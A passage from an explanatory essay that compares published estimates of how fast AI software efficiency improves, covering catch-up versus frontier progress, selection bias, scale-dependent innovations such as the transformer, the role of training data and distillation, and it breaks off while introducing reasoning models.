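One capability level, a score of 45, accounts for much of the higher figure. The compute needed to reach it appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached it first, using an unusually large amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less. Grok 3 explains only part of the drop, because the compute needed still falls more than 3,000-fold a year without it. Leaving out the whole level while keeping Scher's other weights cuts the average from 57× to about 25×. The median of 16× barely changes, so it is the better summary of this dataset.

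A commenter on the article suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and still found 44× for the weighted average and 16× for the median, and the commenter withdrew that claim. Scher then forecast that the compute needed for one capability level would fall 20-fold over the following year, and the commenter forecast about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about the method's reliability than about the trend.

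As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. That is equivalent to a gain of at least 40-fold per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so although it is smaller, it costs more to run on the same questions, and this extra computation offsets part of the saving in training.

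Scher called all this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match a result that someone has already achieved. They can do this partly by training on the earlier model's output or by copying its methods. Catch-up progress affects how fast AI capabilities spread, but forecasts of human-level AI depend on frontier progress, which is how much further the best models get because of better software.

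The capability index shows that 60× a year is too fast for the frontier. If software there improved 60× a year while training compute grew 5×, effective compute would grow 300×. With a k of 0.168, capability would rise by 0.96 units a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the frontier rose by only 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to growth in effective compute of about 26×. Dividing by the 5× from training compute leaves about 5× for software. This estimate uses the same k as the paper's 6×, so it isn't independent evidence for that figure, but it does show that the 60× catch-up rate is far above the pace of the best models.

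### The estimates side by side

Another estimate comes from research on time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon as depending on both training compute and algorithms. Epoch AI's guide lists the paper's estimate of software progress as 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

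After reviewing this literature for the guide, Anson Ho put the rate at about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. The figure is a judgement, and Ho writes that it might change from one day to the next. It is higher than the 3× in the 2024 study, which Ho co-wrote, and is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range | Halving time of compute needed |
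|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, fixed threshold, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64× | 8.4 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Index, k from all models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× | 8.4 months |
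| Same paper | Index, k from Llama models (main estimate) | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.7 months |
| Same paper | Index, models with the best software | 9× | 3× to 40× | 3.8 months |
| Same paper | Direct comparison of similar models | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.6 months |
| Same paper | Regression on compute and time | 20× | 7× to 40× | 2.8 months |
| Scher | Catch-up, median | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels | 3.0 months |
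| Same article | Catch-up, weighted average | 57× | As above | 2.1 months |
| Same article | Overall judgement on catch-up | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |

Ho doubts that so many methods would point to rapid progress by coincidence. This reasonably supports a rate well above 1×, but the studies are less independent than their number suggests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Scher's article both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and Ho led both of the Epoch AI papers in the table. A systematic error in the compute figures would affect several rows.

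Uncertainty about the rate greatly affects forecasts. In the example from the previous section, software has to become 1,000 times as efficient before AI reaches human level. That would take ten years at 2× a year, three at 10×, and less than two at 50×.

### A comparison at equal compute

Researchers can also hold compute fixed and see how much better models have become. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Epoch AI's guide estimates how much more compute the older software would have needed to match that score, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among other GPT models that do not reason before answering. The result is an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

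The comparison is useful because the two models used the same compute, so a wrong estimate of how fast compute has grown cannot explain the difference between them. But it covers only one pair of models on one test. Over five years, 2× a year compounds to 32× and 5× a year to more than 3,000×, so even this simple case leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about 100. OpenAI may also have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the output of larger models, and the model uses extra computation to reason when it answers. Both would make its training look more efficient than it was.

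*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a broader version of the same check. Among models with similar training compute, capability typically rose by about 0.4 units a year, though it rose by 0.1 in some groups and 1.6 in others. At the paper's average k, a rise of 0.4 units is equivalent to using about 11× as much compute. The equal-compute evidence therefore supports a gain of several times a year, but it doesn't establish whether the slower or faster estimates in the table are more accurate.

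### Laboratories with unequal software

In Ho and colleagues' equation, software quality depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can badly distort the result, because some laboratories have better methods than others and they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

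Estimates of software progress can be biased if laboratories with better methods tend to use more or less data than others. The laboratories with the best methods might use less, because they can compete without a huge training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes such a case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. In a dataset full of such cases, models trained on more data would look only slightly better than models trained on less, so an analyst would underestimate the importance of data and attribute too much of the improvement over the years to software. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the analyst would attribute too little to software.

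Whitfill shows this with a simplified equation that leaves out model size and the irreducible loss E. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βbt − βε

Here ε is how much better or worse a laboratory's software is than the average for its year. Published data do not include ε, so analysts have to leave it out. They estimate b by dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on ln D. If ε tends to be high where D is low, the estimated coefficient on ln D is too small, which makes the estimate of b too large.

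Some evidence points to an error in that direction. In experiments that keep the software fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill's first rough calculation is that the study overstated the rate by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and software would improve by only about 12% a year.

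That correction is probably too large. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the sizes of the models in their data. A rate of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b. It would produce a gain of less than 2× over five years, whereas the MMLU comparison implies at least 2× every year.

Whitfill used a simulation to show how large the problem could be. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the study, assumed that true progress was 45% a year, and varied the correlation between software quality and the amount of data. With a moderate correlation of −0.5, the standard method gave an estimate of 93% a year, about double the assumed rate. With a correlation of +0.5, it gave 16.5%, almost two-thirds below the assumed rate. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to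 differ.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this error by estimating k within a single family of models, which all have the same software, but this leaves a very small sample. Researchers who use many models instead have to make doubtful assumptions about how laboratories differ. Controlled training experiments avoid this tradeoff, because the experimenter decides how much compute each version of the software gets.

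### Undisclosed compute and tuning to tests

Methods based on the model trained with the least compute at each capability level are especially vulnerable to errors, because they rely on outside estimates of training compute. If the database understates a model's compute, that model will look like a breakthrough and set the trend. Models with overstated compute will usually drop out of the calculation. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because of mistaken entries for a couple of models.

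Missing entries can have the same effect. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's capability, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher could not include it without a good estimate of its compute. The line for that level therefore starts with Grok 3, at a higher point than it should, and falls more steeply. Scher also left out post-training compute, which was probably under a tenth of the total for most models in the dataset but was a large part of it for some, including Grok 4.

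Developers can also raise benchmark scores without making a model more useful by training it on material that resembles the test. Newer models are more likely to benefit from this than models released before the test existed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this problem by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies had published results, and so had a reason to target, with benchmarks the companies had never reported.

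Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies had reported, a difference equal to two to three months of frontier progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This makes it less likely that heavy tuning to individual benchmarks explains the fast progress. The test cannot rule out a broader bias, because companies may concentrate on skills that are easy to benchmark, such as mathematics and coding, and progress on unreported tests of those skills would then be fast too. Ho regards tuning as a reason to lower the estimates slightly.

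### Software compared with hardware

Whether software improves more slowly than hardware depends on what counts as hardware. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* figures, chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. Every central estimate of software progress in the table is faster than that. At 3× a year, software efficiency doubles in under eight months. Software would improve more slowly than chips only at the very bottom of some intervals, or after a correction as drastic as Whitfill's ninefold one. The old belief that programs improve more slowly than the machines they run on is therefore very probably wrong for modern AI.

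Total training compute is a higher bar for software progress than chip improvements alone, because it also grows through spending. It has risen about 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020. If software efficiency grows 3× a year, it accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute. At 6× it accounts for 53%, and at 10× for 59%. The two contribute equally if software efficiency also grows 5× a year, which is well inside the range of reasonable estimates, so it is unclear which has grown faster in recent years.

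In earlier years, software clearly contributed less than compute on this measure. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, while software became about 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, and software accounts for 20% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. For language models between 2014 and 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated gains of about 22,000-fold from software and a million-fold from compute, which makes software's share 42%. They extrapolated the software figure from the average trend, and no pair of models in their dataset showed a gain close to that large.

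These shares come from different methods and kinds of AI, so software may not be catching up as they suggest. Ho and colleagues attributed only 5% to 40% of the improvement in prediction itself to algorithms, after averaging what each factor contributed in different combinations with the others. The algorithms' contribution also shrank over time, as companies spent much more on compute. If software now contributes as much as compute, much of the change has come since that study ended, in the years when post-training became important.

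AI models can improve without a larger final training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. By the usual accounting, the whole improvement came from software. But OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Some of that compute went into the experiments that produced the better software, and GPT-5's training compute doesn't include those experiments.

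## Whether software progress depends on growing compute

Premise 3 of the argument from software alone is that software can keep improving without matching growth in compute. We cannot test this with past growth rates, because training runs were growing at the same time. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have found the same improvements but saved less compute with them, or they might never have found them. There is better evidence for the first possibility. Experiments published in November 2025 indicate that the transformer, the largest single improvement in language models, saves far more compute in a large training run than in a small one.

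### Parallel shifts and changes of slope

A scale-independent innovation shifts the scaling line without changing its slope, so it saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. A scale-dependent innovation also makes the line steeper, so it saves a larger proportion in larger runs. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorted innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, based partly on which models used them.

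A simplified scaling law shows how much a steeper line matters. Let T be training compute, and suppose that the loss L approaches its floor E as a power of T:

L − E = a / Tᵖ

If two versions of the software have the same exponent p and differ only in the constant a, their lines are parallel on logarithmic axes. If the new software has a larger exponent q, the compute efficiency gain is proportional to T^(q/p − 1). If q is 30% larger than p, the gain grows as T^0.3, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, since 10^0.3 is about 2. The table uses invented numbers to compare such an innovation with a scale-independent one.

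| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from a scale-independent innovation | Gain from a scale-dependent innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3× | 2× |
| 10²¹ | 3× | 4× |
| 10²² | 3× | 8× |
| 10²³ | 3× | 16× |

Suppose a company adopts the scale-dependent innovation at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes its training runs ten times larger each year. An analyst who compares its models with the old software will see efficiency double every year for three years, although the company has invented nothing new. A rival that stays at 10²⁰ FLOP will see a single gain of 2×.

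### Putting old parts back into a modern model

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led team tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is equivalent to guessing the next token from 200 equally likely options, so these models were very weak.

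| Newer part | What the part does | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Normalization before each layer's main step instead of after it | Keeps signals within a stable range | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | Does the same job with a simpler formula | 1.09× |
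| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are as training goes on | under 1.05× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.87× (1.67× in a later version of the paper) |

The combined saving was even smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers restored four old parts at once, in a model close to the original 2017 transformer. Based on the separate tests, they expected it to need 3.4 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.3 times as much. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T. Old parts work better together, so testing them one at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

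The modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design it replaced. The figure is 7.9 in a later version of the paper. The researchers used other studies to estimate further gains of 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network for each token, 3× from better data, and 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the original 6.3×, these gains come to about 60×, less than 1/350 of the 22,000× the researchers set out to explain.

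### Two changes that grow with scale

The researchers next asked whether the missing gains appear only at larger scales. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted a line to the best results. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To reach a loss of 4.4, equivalent to choosing among about 80 equally likely tokens, it needed 26 times as much. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, places a gain of about this size at roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP.

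Neither the parts added to the transformer since 2017 nor the use of AdamW instead of the older optimizer changed the slope much, so their benefit was nearly independent of scale in the range tested.

The researchers also analysed mathematically, without training new models, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, with a smaller increase in training text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found, while training a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should use a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. The two rules work about equally well at some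 scales, around 10²⁰ FLOP by Forethought's reading of the analysis. As training runs grow larger, the 2020 rule wastes more compute because it makes the model too large for the amount of text.

Extending the fitted lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the researchers use as the frontier for 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance of model size and data contributes 846×, and moving to the Chinchilla balance contributes nearly 10×. Everything else they counted contributes about 2.6×. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total.

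The same method gives 6,930× at the compute frontier of 2023, about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenization and many small innovations could explain the difference. The two figures are reasonably close compared with the earlier discrepancy of more than 350×, but this only modestly supports the extrapolation because the 22,000× estimate is itself very uncertain.

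Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which model an analyst chooses as a baseline. The researchers imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that grow with the compute frontier but never change in design. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, an annual growth rate of zero. An analyst could therefore record years of exponential progress over an obsolete design even if the best available software did not improve.

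### How far to trust the extrapolation

By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers therefore extended their lines by about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 frontier and six to reach the 2025 frontier. If the gain grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the result by a factor of four over six orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²³ FLOP or is likely to, so the results at the top of the range can't be checked directly.

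Estimates at intermediate scales provide a partial check on the extrapolation, which puts the transformer's advantage at 91× for the compute available in 2017. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both are lower, but even 20× is about three times the 6× measured at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which supports the claim that the advantage grows. A 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which the paper reviews, also supports the claim because it found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech as well. Other studies found little difference in slope, though they compared different pairs of architectures.

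A more serious worry is that the LSTMs may have been tuned less well than the transformers. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs. In one of their tests, turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings at larger sizes might make the LSTM's line steeper and shrink the extrapolated gain.

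The researchers also ran no experiments on training data. In a study they cite, most common web datasets differed in efficiency by less than a factor of three, but the creators of one carefully chosen dataset claimed a 10× gain. Data selection can also change the slope. The experiments didn't cover post-training either, including the shift to reasoning models, which by a separate estimate was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. So the 91% is a share of the pretraining gains the researchers counted, which exclude much of the recent progress in AI.

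There is evidence that they understated scale dependence in at least one place. They treated mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× improvement, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

A different measurement suggests that software has improved considerably at a fixed, modest level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the reduction to algorithms, but faster chips also shorten training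 time. Even if chips account for part of the reduction, the rest is hard to reconcile with the 1.3× gain from updating the 2017 transformer. The most likely explanation is better data and other innovations that the experiments left out.

### Progress at a fixed scale

Forethought uses the MIT results to estimate what would have happened if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025. Efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Even the slower rate depends mostly on the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers, without which the doubling time would be much longer.

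Cunningham and colleagues summarize the experiments as showing progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at the frontier, for pretraining alone. The small-scale rate is almost the same as the recent growth in chip performance per dollar, which is 49% a year. So software can appear to improve much faster than chips for companies training the largest models, but no faster for a university group training small ones.

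This gives some support to the causal meaning of "software lags hardware", that good software helps only once hardware has grown. Moravec's account of programs waiting for faster machines fits the transformer fairly well, since most of its estimated advantage appeared as training runs grew. But growing compute isn't the only source of the benefit. The transformer also saved compute in the smallest experiments, and the GPT-2 comparison suggests that progress continues without larger models.

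Comparisons between finished models point in a similar direction. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, separating the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. They found that some developers had more efficient methods, but higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. This shows how hard it is to build a leading model through clever software alone. It is weaker evidence about premise 3, because a gap between two companies' models is different from the progress either would make with its compute held constant.

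The distinction matters for proposals to limit AI development. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters warn that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make a capped run 243 times as effective after five years. If effectiveness instead doubled every 13 months, the run would be only about 25 times as effective. The cap would then hold back AI for longer than its drafters expected, unless researchers found better methods designed for runs of that size.

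### Algorithms that wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues express the problem as a choice between two equations. The usual one is

capability = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling T, so capability can rise indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips if researchers keep improving A. They consider this equation conclusively refuted by the MIT experiments, and for contrast they give an extreme case of scale dependence:

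capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 10, in arbitrary units. When A rises from 2 to 10, capability rises from 20 to 100, as it would under the usual equation. When A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because there is too little compute for better algorithms to help. If T then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. With compute held constant, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

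A long record of fast software progress does not establish premise 3, because the two equations give identical results as long as T keeps growing and stays ahead of A. We could tell which one is true only if compute growth paused. Real scale dependence is milder than in the second equation. A steeper scaling line still brings a gain on fixed compute, though a smaller one, whereas min(A, T) stops rising once A passes a fixed T.

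Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation more favourable to premise 3. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected larger training runs. They gain little by perfecting a method for computers that their company is about to replace, or by designing one that needs far more compute than anyone can afford. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods suited to the chips they had. On this view, the bias toward large scale reflects the incentives of a period of rapid growth, and progress on fixed compute might be faster than the small-scale experiments imply.

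Nobody has tested this explanation directly. University groups and smaller companies have long had a reason to look for savings at small scale, which is some evidence against there being many large ones left to find. But they have had much less money and fewer researchers than the leading companies, so their record is a poor guide to what a full effort would find.

### Measuring the gain at last year's compute

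Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of software progress but argues that the bias is probably small in the figures AI companies use internally. His argument depends on when a company measures the gain. In his hypothetical example, described in the first section, a company's largest training run grows from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 to 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the company measures a gain of about 3.3×.

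Measuring at the new model's compute gives the new software the benefit of the larger training run. To see what it would have achieved without more compute, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 software and only 10²⁵ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 software would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model:

(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5×

Both calculations use the same new software. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the 3.3× came from using that software in a larger run, and the other three quarters would have remained if compute had stayed fixed.

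Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the difference smaller. After each measurement, the new software becomes the baseline for the next one. Later increases in compute then help the baseline too, so the growing advantage of an old innovation does not count again as new progress. At the other extreme, the MIT researchers kept the LSTM as their baseline, so all the growth in the transformer's advantage counted as software progress.

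Measuring improvements more often reduces the overstatement. In the example above, measuring once a year at the new model's compute overstates the fixed-compute gain by 33%. Suppose instead that the year's improvements arrive in four equal steps, that the gain from each grows as a power of compute, and that the company measures each step as it arrives. Compute then grows only 1.3-fold between measurements, instead of threefold, and only one quarter's compute growth inflates each measured gain. By a rough calculation, the overstatement for the whole year falls to about 7%.

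This is a good answer to the worry about measurement if companies do measure progress this way. Davidson is guessing about their methods, and he asks them to publish the comparison at last year's compute. Most published estimates work differently. Ho and colleagues, for example, fitted a single trend to more than a decade of models, so growing compute could inflate their result much more.

Davidson's correction also assumes that researchers have already found the new algorithms. It shows how well the 2026 software would work on 2025's compute, but the company developed that software while its stock of chips was growing. With fewer chips, it might have developed worse software.

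### Compute for testing ideas

Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. They usually train one model with a proposed change and one without it, then repeat the comparison with different settings and model sizes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model. Other studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies and in the development of OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. Software progress can therefore depend on growing compute even when the final training run does not grow, as happened with GPT-5.

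Small experiments would be a way around this problem if their results reliably predicted those of large ones. A stock of chips that can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year can run 10,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, but only ten of 10²⁶. The MIT researchers warn that a transformative idea may look modest in a small test, as the transformer did with its 6× gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP. An idea that improves large models could even make small ones worse, so a company that tested only small models would discard it.

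The benefit of some techniques may depend on how much compute is available. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that removing poor-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that removing nothing is best when there is enough compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning also seems to need a minimum scale, because a model that almost never solves a problem earns too few rewards to learn much. Several studies have found that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody has measured how the efficiency gain from such training changes with compute.

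More compute can also make a good idea easier to recognize. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. With the compute available then, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM (a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient), and researchers could hardly miss the improvement. In a small experiment, a well-tuned LSTM might hide most of the transformer's advantage. If discovery usually works this way, each increase in compute lets researchers find a new set of improvements, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gradually run out of improvements to find.

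Better software partly offsets the shortage of compute by letting researchers train a model of a given quality with less of it, so they can test more ideas on the same chips. It helps less when an idea must be tested at a particular number of FLOP. Extra research labour might also compensate, if people or AI systems chose experiments more carefully and learned more from each one. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this has already happened to some extent. Citing a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, he writes that more labour has roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting a compute limit. In his view this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a limit could still appear later, and the evidence does not settle how much progress depends on larger training runs.

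Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to measure how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. A company could get a clearer answer by randomly varying how much labour and compute its research teams get, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

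## What the gains consist of: algorithms, data, post-training and cheaper use

Anson Ho guesses that software efficiency grows 10× a year. At that rate, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2 came out in 2019, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Both models are transformers, but DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture-of-experts structure and newer methods for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the others) and for tracking word order. In Epoch AI's guide to software progress, Ho finds it hard to believe that such changes explain a factor of a million.

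The million-fold figure comes from extrapolating a guess of 10× a year over six years. At 3× a year, the gain would be only about 730×. Ho thinks progress may have sped up since post-training became important, so the 10× rate may not apply to the earlier years. Even so, known design changes seem too small to explain the gain. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM can't be part of the explanation, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

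Ho's other possible explanation, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge, is better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Ho adds that AI capabilities rose in the year before he wrote, although training compute barely grew. Better data explains that more easily than old innovations becoming more useful at larger scale.

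### Old recipes and new data

Patel and Han (2026) tested this explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and an openly published model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and other training settings) from that year. They then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

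The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses more elaborate filtering. One filtering method of this kind trains a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use pretraining loss, because a model trained on one kind of text has an advantage in predicting that kind. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so a new dataset helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one. Adding one contribution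 for the recipe and another for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores.

If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT-led paper, had credited better data with only 3×, a figure it took from other research. Patel and Han's result therefore accounts for much of the progress that paper's experiments left out. Even so, 1.9× a year is slow compared with most published estimates of software progress.

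It is unclear how far the split applies to large models, because the biggest run in the experiment used about a fifty-millionth of the compute that went into Grok 4. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so bad text crowds out good text, while a large one may be able to absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times in training produces a worse model than using a larger, less filtered dataset. This is a serious problem for leading companies, which train on up to 100 times as much text as they would under the Chinchilla balance, to keep their models small and cheap to run.

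The experiment probably also undervalues the recipes. Patel and Han argue that much architecture research makes large training runs possible. As models and chip clusters grow, updates to the network can become too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Better initialization, better placement of normalization steps and faster attention code prevent such failures. A method like this might save almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but be necessary for a run at 10²⁵ FLOP to work.

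The choice of test may also favour improvements in data. OLMES contains questions about knowledge and reasoning, and filters that select informative, well-written pages should help most on those, so the 12× is best read as a gain on that sort of question.

### Learning from other models

Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, which is training text that AI models write. They consider it crucial to whether data can keep driving progress, because the supply of human-written web text is limited and filtering can improve a fixed collection only up to a point. They have no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail, but if it does, the main source of pretraining gains in their experiment will stall.

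In an early case of distillation, researchers used the language model BERT to train a smaller model, DistilBERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

Suppose training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3. An analyst who records only the 3 will report an efficiency gain of about 33×. But the developer needed the teacher to make the student, so the first student took 103 units in total, slightly more than the teacher alone. If the developer makes ten students from the same teacher, the total is 130 units, or 13 for each, and the gain is just under 8×. Counting the compute used to generate the training text would lower the gain further.

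Such a gain helps a company that wants many cheap models, but it is catch-up progress in Scher's sense, because the teacher model has to exist first. Distillation may matter less for the most capable models, though Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

Developers can also make synthetic data without copying a stronger model. They can use a lot of computation to have a model answer a problem, keep the good answers, and train a model on them so that it answers well with less computation. The Go program AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing against itself. Gains of this kind are hard to classify as data or algorithms, because a better algorithm produced the better data.

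Ho isn't convinced that data explains all the fast estimates. Some of the studies he reviews tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

### Post-training

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. The company probably made it by training GPT-4o further with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, measures the gain from reasoning as the extra pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to do as well as o1.

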